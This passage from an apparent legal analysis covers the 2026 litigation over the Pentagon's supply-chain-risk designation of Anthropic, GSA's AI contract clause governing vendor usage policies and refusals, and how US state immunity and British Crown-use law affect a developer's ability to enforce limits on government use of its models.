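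Lin held that distrust of this kind did not satisfy section 3252. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", and she saw no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Officials had also acted as if they did not expect sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, Michael had kept negotiating after writing his memorandum, and other officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. The Pentagon admitted procedural errors, and its records did not describe any less intrusive measure it had considered.

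Hegseth's February 27 order also failed because it forbade defense contractors to deal with Anthropic even on unrelated work. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, but it does not authorize such a ban, which Lin called a "secondary boycott". Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. Lin also ruled that the government should have given the company a hearing before imposing the measures. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, along with some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

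The America First Policy Institute objected to the decision. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, which Lin said it was free to do, but it does not make the existing one an adversary, which section 3252 requires.

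### The majority in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude under the 2018 Act despite Lin's injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at oral argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said he was still concerned that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

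The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026, with Katsas and Rao in the majority. Katsas began with the text of the statute, which defines a supply chain risk to include the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product to "deny" its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and its restrictions had stopped government users "on more than one occasion". Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but saw no need for a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

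The wording partly supports this reading. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate". In 2018 it also wrote "any person" where the 2010 law had said "an adversary". Katsas could therefore rule for the Pentagon while writing that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute.

Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is the majority's best response to the evidence that persuaded Lin. A customer that wants current models has to keep accepting new ones, and each could refuse requests that the previous one accepted. Testing reduces this risk but covers only the situations that the testers think of, so a model might pass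 every test and still refuse an unusual order during a war.

The argument is less convincing as a reason to single out Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI runs filters on its Pentagon service and says it keeps full discretion over them, so it could also "manipulate" its product in Katsas's sense. Anthropic differed in its refusal to sign the contract term and in the dispute over the overseas operation. Katsas wrote that the dispute left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". A contractual prohibition does not change how a model works, so on this reasoning it mattered mainly as evidence of what Anthropic might train into the next version.

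Katsas also rejected the argument that Hegseth should have tried something milder. A "clean break", he wrote, avoided the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. Declining to renew Anthropic's agreement would not have removed Claude from the contractors' products, so the Pentagon had a reason to go further. But the test under the statute is whether milder measures were reasonably available, and the expense of examining every use does not rule out narrower measures. The Pentagon could, for example, have limited the exclusion to weapons systems.

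Anthropic's objection to the lack of advance notice also failed. The Pentagon had claimed urgency and sent its supporting materials on March 19, more than two weeks after the decision. Anthropic then responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. The majority held that any error was harmless because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge". This reasoning is weak because an official who has publicly called his decision "final", as Hegseth did on February 27, is less likely to change his mind than one who has not yet decided. The majority also found no due process violation, because the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after the decision.

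### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" in light of the terms listed before it in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the word covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its restrictions and had negotiated over them for months. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Clearinghouse wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition.

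Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the more specific words before it, and "otherwise manipulate" suits that approach. A broader reading has odd results, because it could cover almost any supplier that designs a product to do some things and not others. If motive is irrelevant, a company that sells the Pentagon a drone with a built-in altitude limit has arguably manipulated the drone's operation so as to deny a use. The majority could answer that the official must also find a threat to national security, so the altitude limit would rarely matter, but that answer leaves the scope of the law largely to the official who wants to use it.

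Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also supports Henderson's reading. Frazier criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that the legislative history shows Congress had different threats in mind. Such history is useful where the text is unclear, as it is here, but textualist judges may give it little weight.

Henderson was also concerned that the company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

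Henderson probably has the better reading. The majority can point to differences between the two statutes, but Congress could have replaced "an adversary" with "any person" just to cover a saboteur whose loyalties are unknown. That change does not show that Congress wanted to treat an openly stated contract term as tampering.

### Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech?

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, but they disagreed about whether that advocacy caused the exclusion. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions without that speech.

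Lin found direct evidence of motive in what officials wrote. In a post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote that the risk grew when the company began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two prohibitions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for secret work. She found no discussion of a supply chain risk until after the disagreement became public.

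The government argued that contract negotiations are not protected speech, and that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected both arguments. She rejected the second based on a court filing in which the government said that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She reasoned that, if so, the company could not have avoided the measures by signing.

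Katsas reached the opposite conclusion about the section 4713 designation. He wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company would not accept "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because it supported AI regulation.

Hegseth's ultimatum is good evidence for this view. He told Anthropic he would designate it if it rejected the term by a fixed time, and he apparently did not demand that it stop criticizing him. The filing Lin relied on shows that the government's explanation had changed by the time the case reached court. It is weaker evidence of what Hegseth would have done on February 27 if Anthropic had agreed. But the majority's account fits poorly with Michael's memorandum, which lists the company's public statements among his reasons. Lin was also judging broader measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and a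 disagreement over one contract term does little to explain them.

Neither ruling gives a developer a free speech right to impose a usage limit on the government. Lin protected Anthropic's public and private arguments for its limits and left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. A developer that refuses an "any lawful use" term and never discusses it in public may have more trouble proving retaliation than Anthropic did.

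### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their decision, or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier rulings of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit.

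A week later, supporters including former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians filed briefs backing Anthropic, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. That is a small sample, and full appeals courts rehear very few of the cases their panels decide. This case is still a stronger candidate than most because of the breadth of the majority's reading and the split with Lin over speech.

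The designation remains in force until the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes. Congress gave challenges to an exclusion to the D.C. Circuit alone, so no other appeals court can adopt Henderson's reading of section 4713 in such a case. The decision therefore applies to suppliers across the country.

### A limit as grounds for exclusion

The D.C. Circuit's decision allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier for insisting on a usage limit, at least where the supplier can also build that limit into its product. The exclusion covers the supplier's own contracts and other companies' use of its products in their work for the Pentagon. The supplier receives no compensation for the lost business under the ruling, and even Lin's decision gave Anthropic only court orders. The two prohibitions may therefore have cost Anthropic far more than the $200 million ceiling on its agreement.

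Neither court decided whether the prohibitions bound the Pentagon while it continued to use Claude. Anthropic did not allege that the Pentagon had violated them, so the judges had no reason to interpret "mass surveillance" or decide which terms still applied after the relationship ended. If a Pentagon office had used Claude to search Americans' phone records in June, the September ruling would not have excused the search, and Lin's ruling would not have given Anthropic a way to stop it.

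The majority's reasoning also creates a difficult choice for developers. Training a model to refuse surveillance enforces the limit without a court or access to the customer's prompts, but Katsas treated such training as manipulation. A developer could reduce the risk of exclusion by writing its limits only into the contract and leaving them out of the model. It would then depend on a promise that a court would be unlikely to order the Pentagon to keep, and it could not monitor whether the Pentagon was keeping it.

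## Rewriting the terms: the GSA's AI contract clause

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over prohibitions that were already in their agreement. An agency that writes its own standard terms can avoid such a dispute by overriding a usage policy before anyone places an order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that civilian agencies use to buy commercial products, tried this in March 2026 with a clause for AI purchases. The GSA dropped the two most aggressive provisions in June, and the final version took effect on October 19.

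The clause, numbered 552.239-7001 in GSA's acquisition regulation (GSAR), departed from how agencies had been buying software. Many agencies order through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. They normally get only the rights in the vendor's standard license, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA had spent about a decade accommodating such licenses, as JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes.

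### The March draft

GSA issued its first draft of the clause on March 6, two days after Anthropic received notice that the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let agencies put a vendor's AI to "any lawful Government purpose", under a license that the vendor could not revoke before the contract ended. It would also have overridden any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the contractor or a "Service Provider", a company that supplies the AI system but is not a party to the contract. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that limits on lawful use in a vendor's standard terms "would likely be ineffective". A civilian agency would not have had to obey a ban on surveillance in a vendor's usage policy.

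The clause would have required resellers to license the system for every lawful purpose, even though a reseller can pass on only the rights that the developer has given it. It would also have made resellers responsible for the developer's compliance, even where, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes, they had no control over the model. If a reseller's agreement with the developer still contained the usage policy, the reseller could have breached one contract or the other.

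The license dealt with legal permission. The draft also regulated the system's behavior by forbidding it to turn down a request for output or analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

Suppose an agency asks a model to write psychological profiles of people who apply for benefits, and the vendor's policy forbids this. The vendor's filter might block the request, or the model might decline it because of standing instructions from the vendor or because of its training. The draft's ban covered all of these refusals if they came from the vendor's own policy. A vendor that accepted the government's legal terms but left its safeguards running would still have broken the contract.

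The draft's one exception was that vendors did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. The vendor in this example would therefore have had to switch off the filter and rewrite the instructions, but could have left the trained refusal in place. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) reads the ban similarly, as a limit on filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is running.

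The exception did not fit well with the rule. In joint comments with other civil liberties groups, EFF (2026) called the two provisions contradictory, since a refusal that comes from training is still a refusal. They can be reconciled if the exception limits only what a vendor must do about such refusals. But that does not settle whether vendors would have to train future models without guardrails, a question the Coalition for Government Procurement raised in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for companies that sell to the government. A vendor could have argued that the exception covered any model it supplied, and the government could have replied that building a new model is not "retraining" an old one.

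If the vendor was right, the draft would have encouraged developers to move their restrictions from filters they can adjust for each customer into the model's weights. That would have conflicted with the government's desire for fewer refusals. It would also have been risky for developers after September, when the D.C. Circuit treated trained refusals as a possible ground for excluding a supplier.

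The draft also did not define "discretionary". Gibson Dunn read the ban as covering any safeguard beyond what the law requires, and the law requires few refusals. The Coalition for Government Procurement pointed out that the ban could cover refusals to explain how to build weapons or to encourage self-harm. GSA probably did not intend that, but a contractor would have had to rely on the agency not to apply the ban that way.

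The draft let an agency and a vendor jointly revise the license and the ban on refusals for a particular order. An agency that had no objection to a usage policy could therefore have agreed to follow it, and the draft mainly changed which side had to ask for an exception.

### What changed in June

Industry objected mainly on commercial grounds. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, warned that the draft could limit agencies' access to commercial AI and did not match White House guidance on buying it. The Coalition for Government Procurement argued that agencies could not buy current models under the draft, because they all contain guardrails. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman thought some of the draft's requirements were overdue, but in Lawfare she called others "wildly inconsistent with commercial buying practices".

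Other groups objected to lawfulness as the only limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit, called legality "a necessary, but ultimately insufficient, standard" and noted that what counts as legal depends on the administration in power. Nextgov/FCW's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks* (2026) describes the group's examples, which included profiling benefits applicants and screening employees for loyalty. The group argued that officials might do such things in good faith, just to make an agency more efficient. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked GSA to prohibit some uses, including mass surveillance and the automated denial of benefits without human review, and to let contracts add further limits.

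The government had a reasonable case for the draft. Agencies, unlike software companies, answer to Congress and the courts for what they do, and an agency carrying out a lawful duty should not learn partway through that its supplier objects. But these are better reasons to agree on permitted uses before the purchase than to override the vendor's usage policy.

GSA published a revised draft on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft dropped both the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals. The new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to carry them out. The clause still overrode conflicting vendor terms.

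The vendors' objection probably carried more weight than the civil liberties groups'. GSA tied the license to what companies already sell, as the vendors had asked, rather than simply adding a list of forbidden uses to the old license. PSC welcomed the narrower license in August but wanted further changes to other parts of the clause.

One June change disadvantaged vendors by requiring the contracting officer's written authorization for any adjustment to the clause, so an agency and a vendor could no longer revise it for an order between themselves. The change matters less than it would have in March, because the narrower license leaves a vendor with fewer terms it would want to change.

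### The final text

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and released the final clause at the end of September. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause takes precedence over any conflicting contractor policy, terms of service or other commercial agreement, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button or browsing a website.

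The clause takes precedence only over terms that conflict with it, so the rest of a vendor's license survives. It covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and processes government data, such as a chatbot or an AI-enabled document tool. It does not apply if the contractor uses the model only on its own internal systems. Older contracts keep their existing terms until someone changes them. GSA planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts in a November 6 update.

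Vendors must also report, within seven days, material changes to a model that increase bias, weaken "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or reduce its accuracy or performance (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The March draft contained a similar duty, so GSA had proposed to forbid some guardrails and to require a warning when others became weaker. The duty in the final clause implies that safeguards are part of what the agency is paying for. It could also work against a developer that trains a new version to refuse more requests. If the refusals affect a lawful task that the agency relies on, the agency could call this worse performance and expect a report.

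The government may now suspend its use of a model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. GSA's 2018 software terms give the vendor no matching right. Suspending use is also a much simpler way to pressure a supplier than designating it a supply chain risk. An official who dislikes a usage policy can stop using the model and wait for the vendor to reconsider.

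The pricing of newer agreements increases this pressure. On October 27, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic for Claude, even though the company was still in litigation with the Pentagon. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that agencies get 40 percent off and pay for what they use, with no minimum purchase, so an agency that suspends Claude stops paying for it. But the expanded agreement also shows that a developer can refuse the Pentagon's terms and remain a civilian supplier.

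The government also keeps the right to test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". A model that declines a task and explains its moral objection might fail such a test. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology as saying that the final clause leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try "to force the hand of a vendor", although less than the earlier drafts did.

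### Does a ban on a lawful use still bind the agency?

A vendor's usage policy can probably bind the government if the contract includes the policy and the agency's order does not call for a use the policy forbids. This assumes that GSA kept the June license in the final clause. Will's account of the final changes does not mention any change to the license.

Suppose a vendor's policy forbids psychological profiling, and a benefits agency orders the model to summarize applications. If the agency then uses it to profile applicants, that use is outside the scope of work. The clause doesn't license it, so the clause doesn't conflict with the vendor's ban, and the ban still applies. Under the March draft, the ban would not have applied as long as the profiling was lawful.

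If the order itself asks for profiles of applicants to help detect fraud, the license covers profiling because it covers the purposes in the order, and the clause prevails over the vendor's policy against it. The vendor could argue that the license extends only to commercially available features and that it doesn't sell profiling to anyone. But the agency would be using the model's ordinary ability to analyze text, and banning one use of that ability does not obviously make that use a separate feature. The vendor would also have to explain why it accepted the order. Its safest course is to refuse the order or have the contracting officer approve an exception in writing.

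Many orders will fall between these two. An agency that wants a general-purpose assistant may describe the work as "support for the agency's mission", which could cover almost anything the agency may lawfully do. Such a broad description would restore much of the March license without repeating its wording. The vendor could reply that general language about a mission does not override a specific prohibition, and that courts try to read the parts of a contract as consistent. I think the vendor has the better argument, but a vendor would be unwise to depend on it. The description of the work in each order now matters more than the wording of the usage policy, and the agency usually writes that description.

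Even a binding prohibition may be hard to enforce. The June draft limited human access to government data and barred vendors from using it to inform their business operations. The final clause adds a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. A log showing that an office had profiled applicants would fit this definition. The vendor's staff may see protected data when the contract requires it, such as for security or technical support, but checking whether the customer has kept its promises is harder to justify. An automated filter avoids part of this problem because no person has to read the request. The clause also no longer forbids refusals based on the vendor's policy. If the agency breaks the prohibition, the vendor will usually have only a claim for money, as OpenAI would under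 its Pentagon agreement.

The clause does not settle what the Pentagon may demand. The March draft covered any government body entitled to buy through GSA, which can include the military. But a Pentagon office buying through GSA would still have to follow Hegseth's January instruction to obtain "any lawful use" terms, and it could write those terms into its order.

### A formal rule or a new statute

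GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from its regulation for a whole category of contracts. The clause remains in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule. GSA plans to start formal rulemaking and take public comments, but it has not set dates.

The formal rule could restore the "any lawful" license, keep the narrower one or list particular uses that agencies may not make of a model. Restoring the March language would bring back industry's objections, which is a reason to think GSA will not try it soon. But a deviation is easier to change than a formal rule. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memo from GSA's senior procurement executive, approved the series that includes this deviation, so another memo could presumably amend it. According to Gibson Dunn, GSA planned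 in March to insert the clause into all existing Schedule contracts through a single mass modification, and it could do the same with a revised clause. A vendor content with its terms in December 2026 may therefore have to renegotiate them.

Congress could give a more lasting answer in a defense bill. The annual defense authorization act deals mainly with the Pentagon, but Congress sometimes uses it to set rules for civilian agencies. For example, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, from which the March draft took its definition of AI, as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2023. If a new act applied only to Pentagon contracts, GSA's clause would stay as it is for civilian buyers. If it required every agency to obtain "any lawful use" rights, contracting officers could no longer agree to a narrower license, and a vendor would have to accept those terms or give up federal sales.

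Congress could also prohibit some of the uses that developers now forbid by contract, such as profiling people who apply for benefits. An "any lawful use" term would no longer permit those uses, and an agency could not avoid the prohibition by changing vendors or rewriting an order.

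## Governments under other rules: US states and the British Crown

Section 1498 covers only the US federal government. If a developer sells to a state police agency or a British ministry, different rules determine what the developer can recover and whether a court can stop the use.

### Blackbeard's ship

In 1996 a salvage company called Intersal found the wreck of Blackbeard's ship, the *Queen Anne's Revenge*, off North Carolina. The state owned the wreck. Intersal hired Frederick Allen to film the recovery, and he registered 13 copyrights, each covering a year of footage. In 2013 Allen complained that the state had put his work online. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the state paid him $15,000 and the two sides agreed in a settlement on how each could use the material. Allen says the state then went beyond what the settlement allowed. The dispute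 that reached the Supreme Court involved five videos and a photograph, according to Knobbe Martens' *Allen v. Cooper*.

States have their own sovereign immunity, which normally prevents private parties from suing them in federal court without their consent. Congress had tried to remove it for patents and copyrights through two statutes that Justice Elena Kagan called "basically identical". Allen sued in 2015, but in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the copyright statute was invalid, so Allen could not recover damages from the state.

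The Court had struck down the patent statute two decades earlier in *Florida Prepaid Postsecondary Education Expense Board v. College Savings Bank* (1999), in which a bank with a patent on a way of financing college tuition accused a Florida agency of infringing it. Congress's power to create patents and copyrights does not let it override state immunity. It can override immunity to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive people of property without due process, but the law must be proportionate to the constitutional violations it addresses. Careless infringement does not violate due process, and even deliberate infringement may not if the state offers an adequate remedy. Congress had found little evidence that states were infringing deliberately and leaving owners without a remedy. Kagan left Congress free to try again with a narrower law.

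Allen then relied on *United States v. Georgia* (2006), under which Congress can remove a state's immunity for conduct that actually violates the Fourteenth Amendment, even if it cannot do so for every infringement. A trial judge let this claim proceed in 2024, but the Fourth Circuit ended the case in January 2026 because Allen had raised the argument too late (*Allen v. Stein*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the argument was correct. Allen's lawyers asked for time until July 20 to seek Supreme Court review (Olive and Adler, 2026, *Application for Extension of Time to File Petition for Writ of Certiorari*). A developer that made the argument from the start might do better, especially if a state had knowingly ignored a license and its own courts offered no remedy.

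North Carolina also passed a statute in 2015, which Allen called "Blackbeard's Law", that made footage of shipwrecks in the state's custody a public record and voided any limit that "any agreement, permit, or license" placed on its use. The state has since repealed it, according to Courthouse News' *Fourth Circuit poised to reject renewed Blackbeard copyright suit* (2025), but another legislature could pass a similar law voiding limits in AI usage policies.

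A developer with an existing contract could challenge such a law under the Constitution's Contracts Clause, which restricts the states but not Congress. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court used the clause to strike down the repeal of a promise to bondholders, and it trusted the state's judgment less because the state's own money was at stake. The clause would not protect a contract signed after the law took effect.

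### Orders against state officials

A state's immunity does not always protect its officials from an injunction. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), railroad shareholders sued to stop Minnesota's attorney general, Edward Young, from enforcing a law that cut railroad rates. The Supreme Court held that an official who enforces an unconstitutional law cannot claim the state's immunity. Courts now use this rule to stop officials from continuing to violate federal law, including patent and copyright law. Such an injunction applies only to future conduct, so a patent or copyright owner receives no damages for past infringement.

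Suppose a state police agency has a copy of a developer's weights under a license that permits copying only for translation, and the agency starts installing new copies to search residents' phone records. If copyright protects the weights and the translation limit is a condition of the license, the developer could ask a federal judge to order the head of the agency to stop, though it would still have to meet the usual requirements for an injunction. Section 1498(b) rules out such an order against a federal agency.

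The agency could avoid the order by deleting the copies when the developer complained and not planning to make more, because there would then be no continuing violation. It might owe nothing for a year of forbidden searches. *Ex parte Young* did not help Allen either. He had asked for an injunction as well as damages, but in 2018 the appeals court ordered all his claims against the state and its officials dismissed.

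A usage policy that is only a contract term is harder to enforce, because contract rights usually come from state law. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot order state officials to obey state law. The developer would have to sue in the state's own courts, on whatever terms the state allows. North Carolina's highest court held in *Smith v. State* (1976) that the state consents to damages suits when it signs a valid contract, but other states set different limits. A developer could ask for a clause consenting to suit, but would need to check that the signing official can waive the state's immunity.

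Cities and counties generally do not share the state's immunity from federal suits, so a developer could seek both damages and an injunction for copyright infringement by a city police department. Private contractors are also more exposed in state work than in federal work, because section 1498 does not move claims against a state's contractor to the state. After the courts dismissed North Carolina from Allen's case, he could still pursue Friends of Queen Anne's Revenge, a nonprofit he accused of taking part in the infringement, and it settled.

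### When copying is a taking

An owner who cannot recover copyright damages from a state may instead claim compensation for a taking. The Takings Clause binds the states, but the Fourth Circuit bars such claims against a state in federal court as long as the state's own courts will hear them. It has kept that rule since *Knick*, which involved a township rather than a state. In that circuit, the owner therefore has to persuade a state court that infringement is a taking.

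The Supreme Court of Texas rejected this argument for a single infringement in *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston System* (2021). Olive sold aerial photographs of Houston through his website. He alleged that the University of Houston downloaded one in 2012, removed the copyright notice and used the photograph to promote its business school. The university took the photograph down when he complained years later, but did not pay him.

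The court assumed that a copyright is property under the Takings Clause. Olive compared the university's copy to the raisins in *Horne*, for which the federal government had to pay. Justice John Devine answered that a farmer whose raisins are taken can no longer keep, use or sell them, whereas Olive could still use his photograph, license it to others and sue other infringers, so the university had violated his copyright without taking it. Devine added that Olive could have sought an injunction against a continuing infringement. The court left open whether a more damaging infringement could be a regulatory taking, which depends on factors such as the economic harm to the owner.

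The decision is open to question because the right to exclude others is most of what a copyright provides. Five days after it, in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter their land for part of the year. The farmers still owned the land and could use it, but they lost some of their right to exclude others. Olive's loss of control over his photograph looks similar. Texas could reply that *Cedar Point* concerned physical entry onto land and its reasoning does not extend to copying.

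Under the Texas court's reasoning, a state agency that secretly ran a copy of a developer's weights would probably not owe compensation for taking the copyright, because the developer could still sell access to the model. The tobacco companies' victory over Massachusetts in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* suggests that a trade secret claim would be stronger if the agency published the weights.

The federal government usually has to pay for infringement but can continue it. A state may owe nothing for past infringement, but a judge can sometimes order its officials to stop. Olive was worse off under the state rule because he wanted a fee. A developer that cares more about preventing surveillance than collecting a royalty might prefer the state rule, provided it can show that the surveillance involves continuing infringement.

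### Crown use of patents

Britain adopted "take and pay" for patents before the United States did. The Crown, meaning the government in its legal capacity, could once use a patented invention without permission or payment. In *Dixon v. London Small Arms* (1876), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this privilege did not cover a private rifle maker supplying the government. Parliament responded in 1883 with a law that made patents binding on the Crown but let departments and their contractors use inventions on terms agreed with the patent holder. If they could not agree, the Treasury set the terms.

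Sections 55 to 59 of the Patents Act 1977 contain the modern rules. A government department, or anyone it has "authorised in writing", may use a patented invention "for the services of the Crown" without the owner's consent. The department must tell the owner about the use unless that would be against the public interest. If the department and the owner cannot agree on terms, a court now sets them. The government pays nothing if it had already recorded or tested the invention before the patent's priority date, usually the date of the first application. Section 59 widens the permitted purposes during a declared emergency.

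"Services of the Crown" covers more than the government's own work. In *Pfizer v. Ministry of Health* (1965), the House of Lords held that treating patients in public hospitals was a service of the Crown, so the health ministry could buy an antibiotic more cheaply from an importer of Italian supplies. British law was therefore fairly clear on hospital medicines decades before the American dispute over Moderna's vaccine.

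In *IPCom v Vodafone* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered how far written authority protects a contractor. Bird & Bird's *When is someone authorised to use a patented invention* explains that the Cabinet Office had authorized Vodafone to run a system that gave emergency responders priority on its mobile network. IPCom said the system infringed its patent. The trial judge accepted Vodafone's argument that written permission to run the system was enough to protect it, even if nobody had mentioned patents and Vodafone could have provided the service without infringing any.

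The appeals court rejected Vodafone's interpretation. Lord Justice Richard Arnold held that the authority must relate to a patented invention, not just to an activity. He thought a department could give it expressly or by ordering something that a contractor could not provide without infringing the patent. He reasoned that suppliers are better placed than the government to check for patents and get licenses. Vodafone's interpretation would also have required the government to pay whenever a contractor chose a patented method over an unpatented one.

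The Defence Secretary had intervened to argue against Vodafone, because a broad defense for contractors would leave the government to pay the compensation. In the Moderna case, the US Justice Department has supported the contractor. The British government had less need of a broad rule because it can authorize infringement afterward. In *Dory v. Sheffield Health Authority* (1991), a patent owner sued two health authorities over machines for treating kidney stones. The Ministry of Defence then retrospectively authorized the supplier, and this ended the owner's infringement claim.

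If a British contractor used a developer's patented method for surveillance, the developer might be able to seek an injunction under *IPCom*. A government department could then defeat that claim by authorizing the use in writing, leaving the developer only a claim for payment. A restriction in the developer's license to the contractor would not help, because section 57 overrides such terms for Crown use unless a department is a party to the agreement.

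Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets minimum standards for government use of patents. Governments must consider each authorization on its merits and pay "adequate remuneration" based on the authorization's economic value. They must first try to negotiate a license, except in an emergency or for "public non-commercial use", which probably includes most military and intelligence work. If they follow these rules, Article 44 lets them limit the patent owner's remedy to payment. TRIPS therefore protects a developer's claim to payment but not its power to refuse the government's use. Its obligations also run between governments, so a developer could not enforce them in an American court against a state that paid nothing.

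### Copyright, secrets and contracts in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of section 1498(b) for copyright. The Court of Appeal mentioned similar Crown use provisions in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, but these concern design right, which protects the shape of articles. Another section of that Act lets the Crown copy a work that its owner supplied in the course of public business, either for the original purpose or for a related one that the owner could have anticipated. The Crown and the owner can agree to exclude this permission, so a clear license condition against surveillance should prevail.

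A developer could therefore sue a British department for ordinary copyright damages. It might also more easily show that copyright protects its weights, because the 1988 Act treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. A court would still have to accept that weights are an original work.

The developer could not get an injunction against the department. Section 21 of the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 bars courts from granting injunctions or specific performance against the Crown in ordinary civil suits, including contract cases. A court can instead declare the parties' rights. A department would normally obey the declaration, but refusing would not be contempt of court. A private contractor has no such protection, so the developer could ask a court to stop the contractor from copying the weights.

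The Crown has no general power to use confidential information either, but the Defence Contracts Act 1958 creates a limited one. It lets a cabinet minister free a military supplier from contractual restrictions on technical information the supplier already has, in return for a fair payment to whoever benefits from the restrictions. The Act also covers copyright restrictions. The minister must usually first give the supplier at least three months to negotiate, but can skip this if secrecy requires it.

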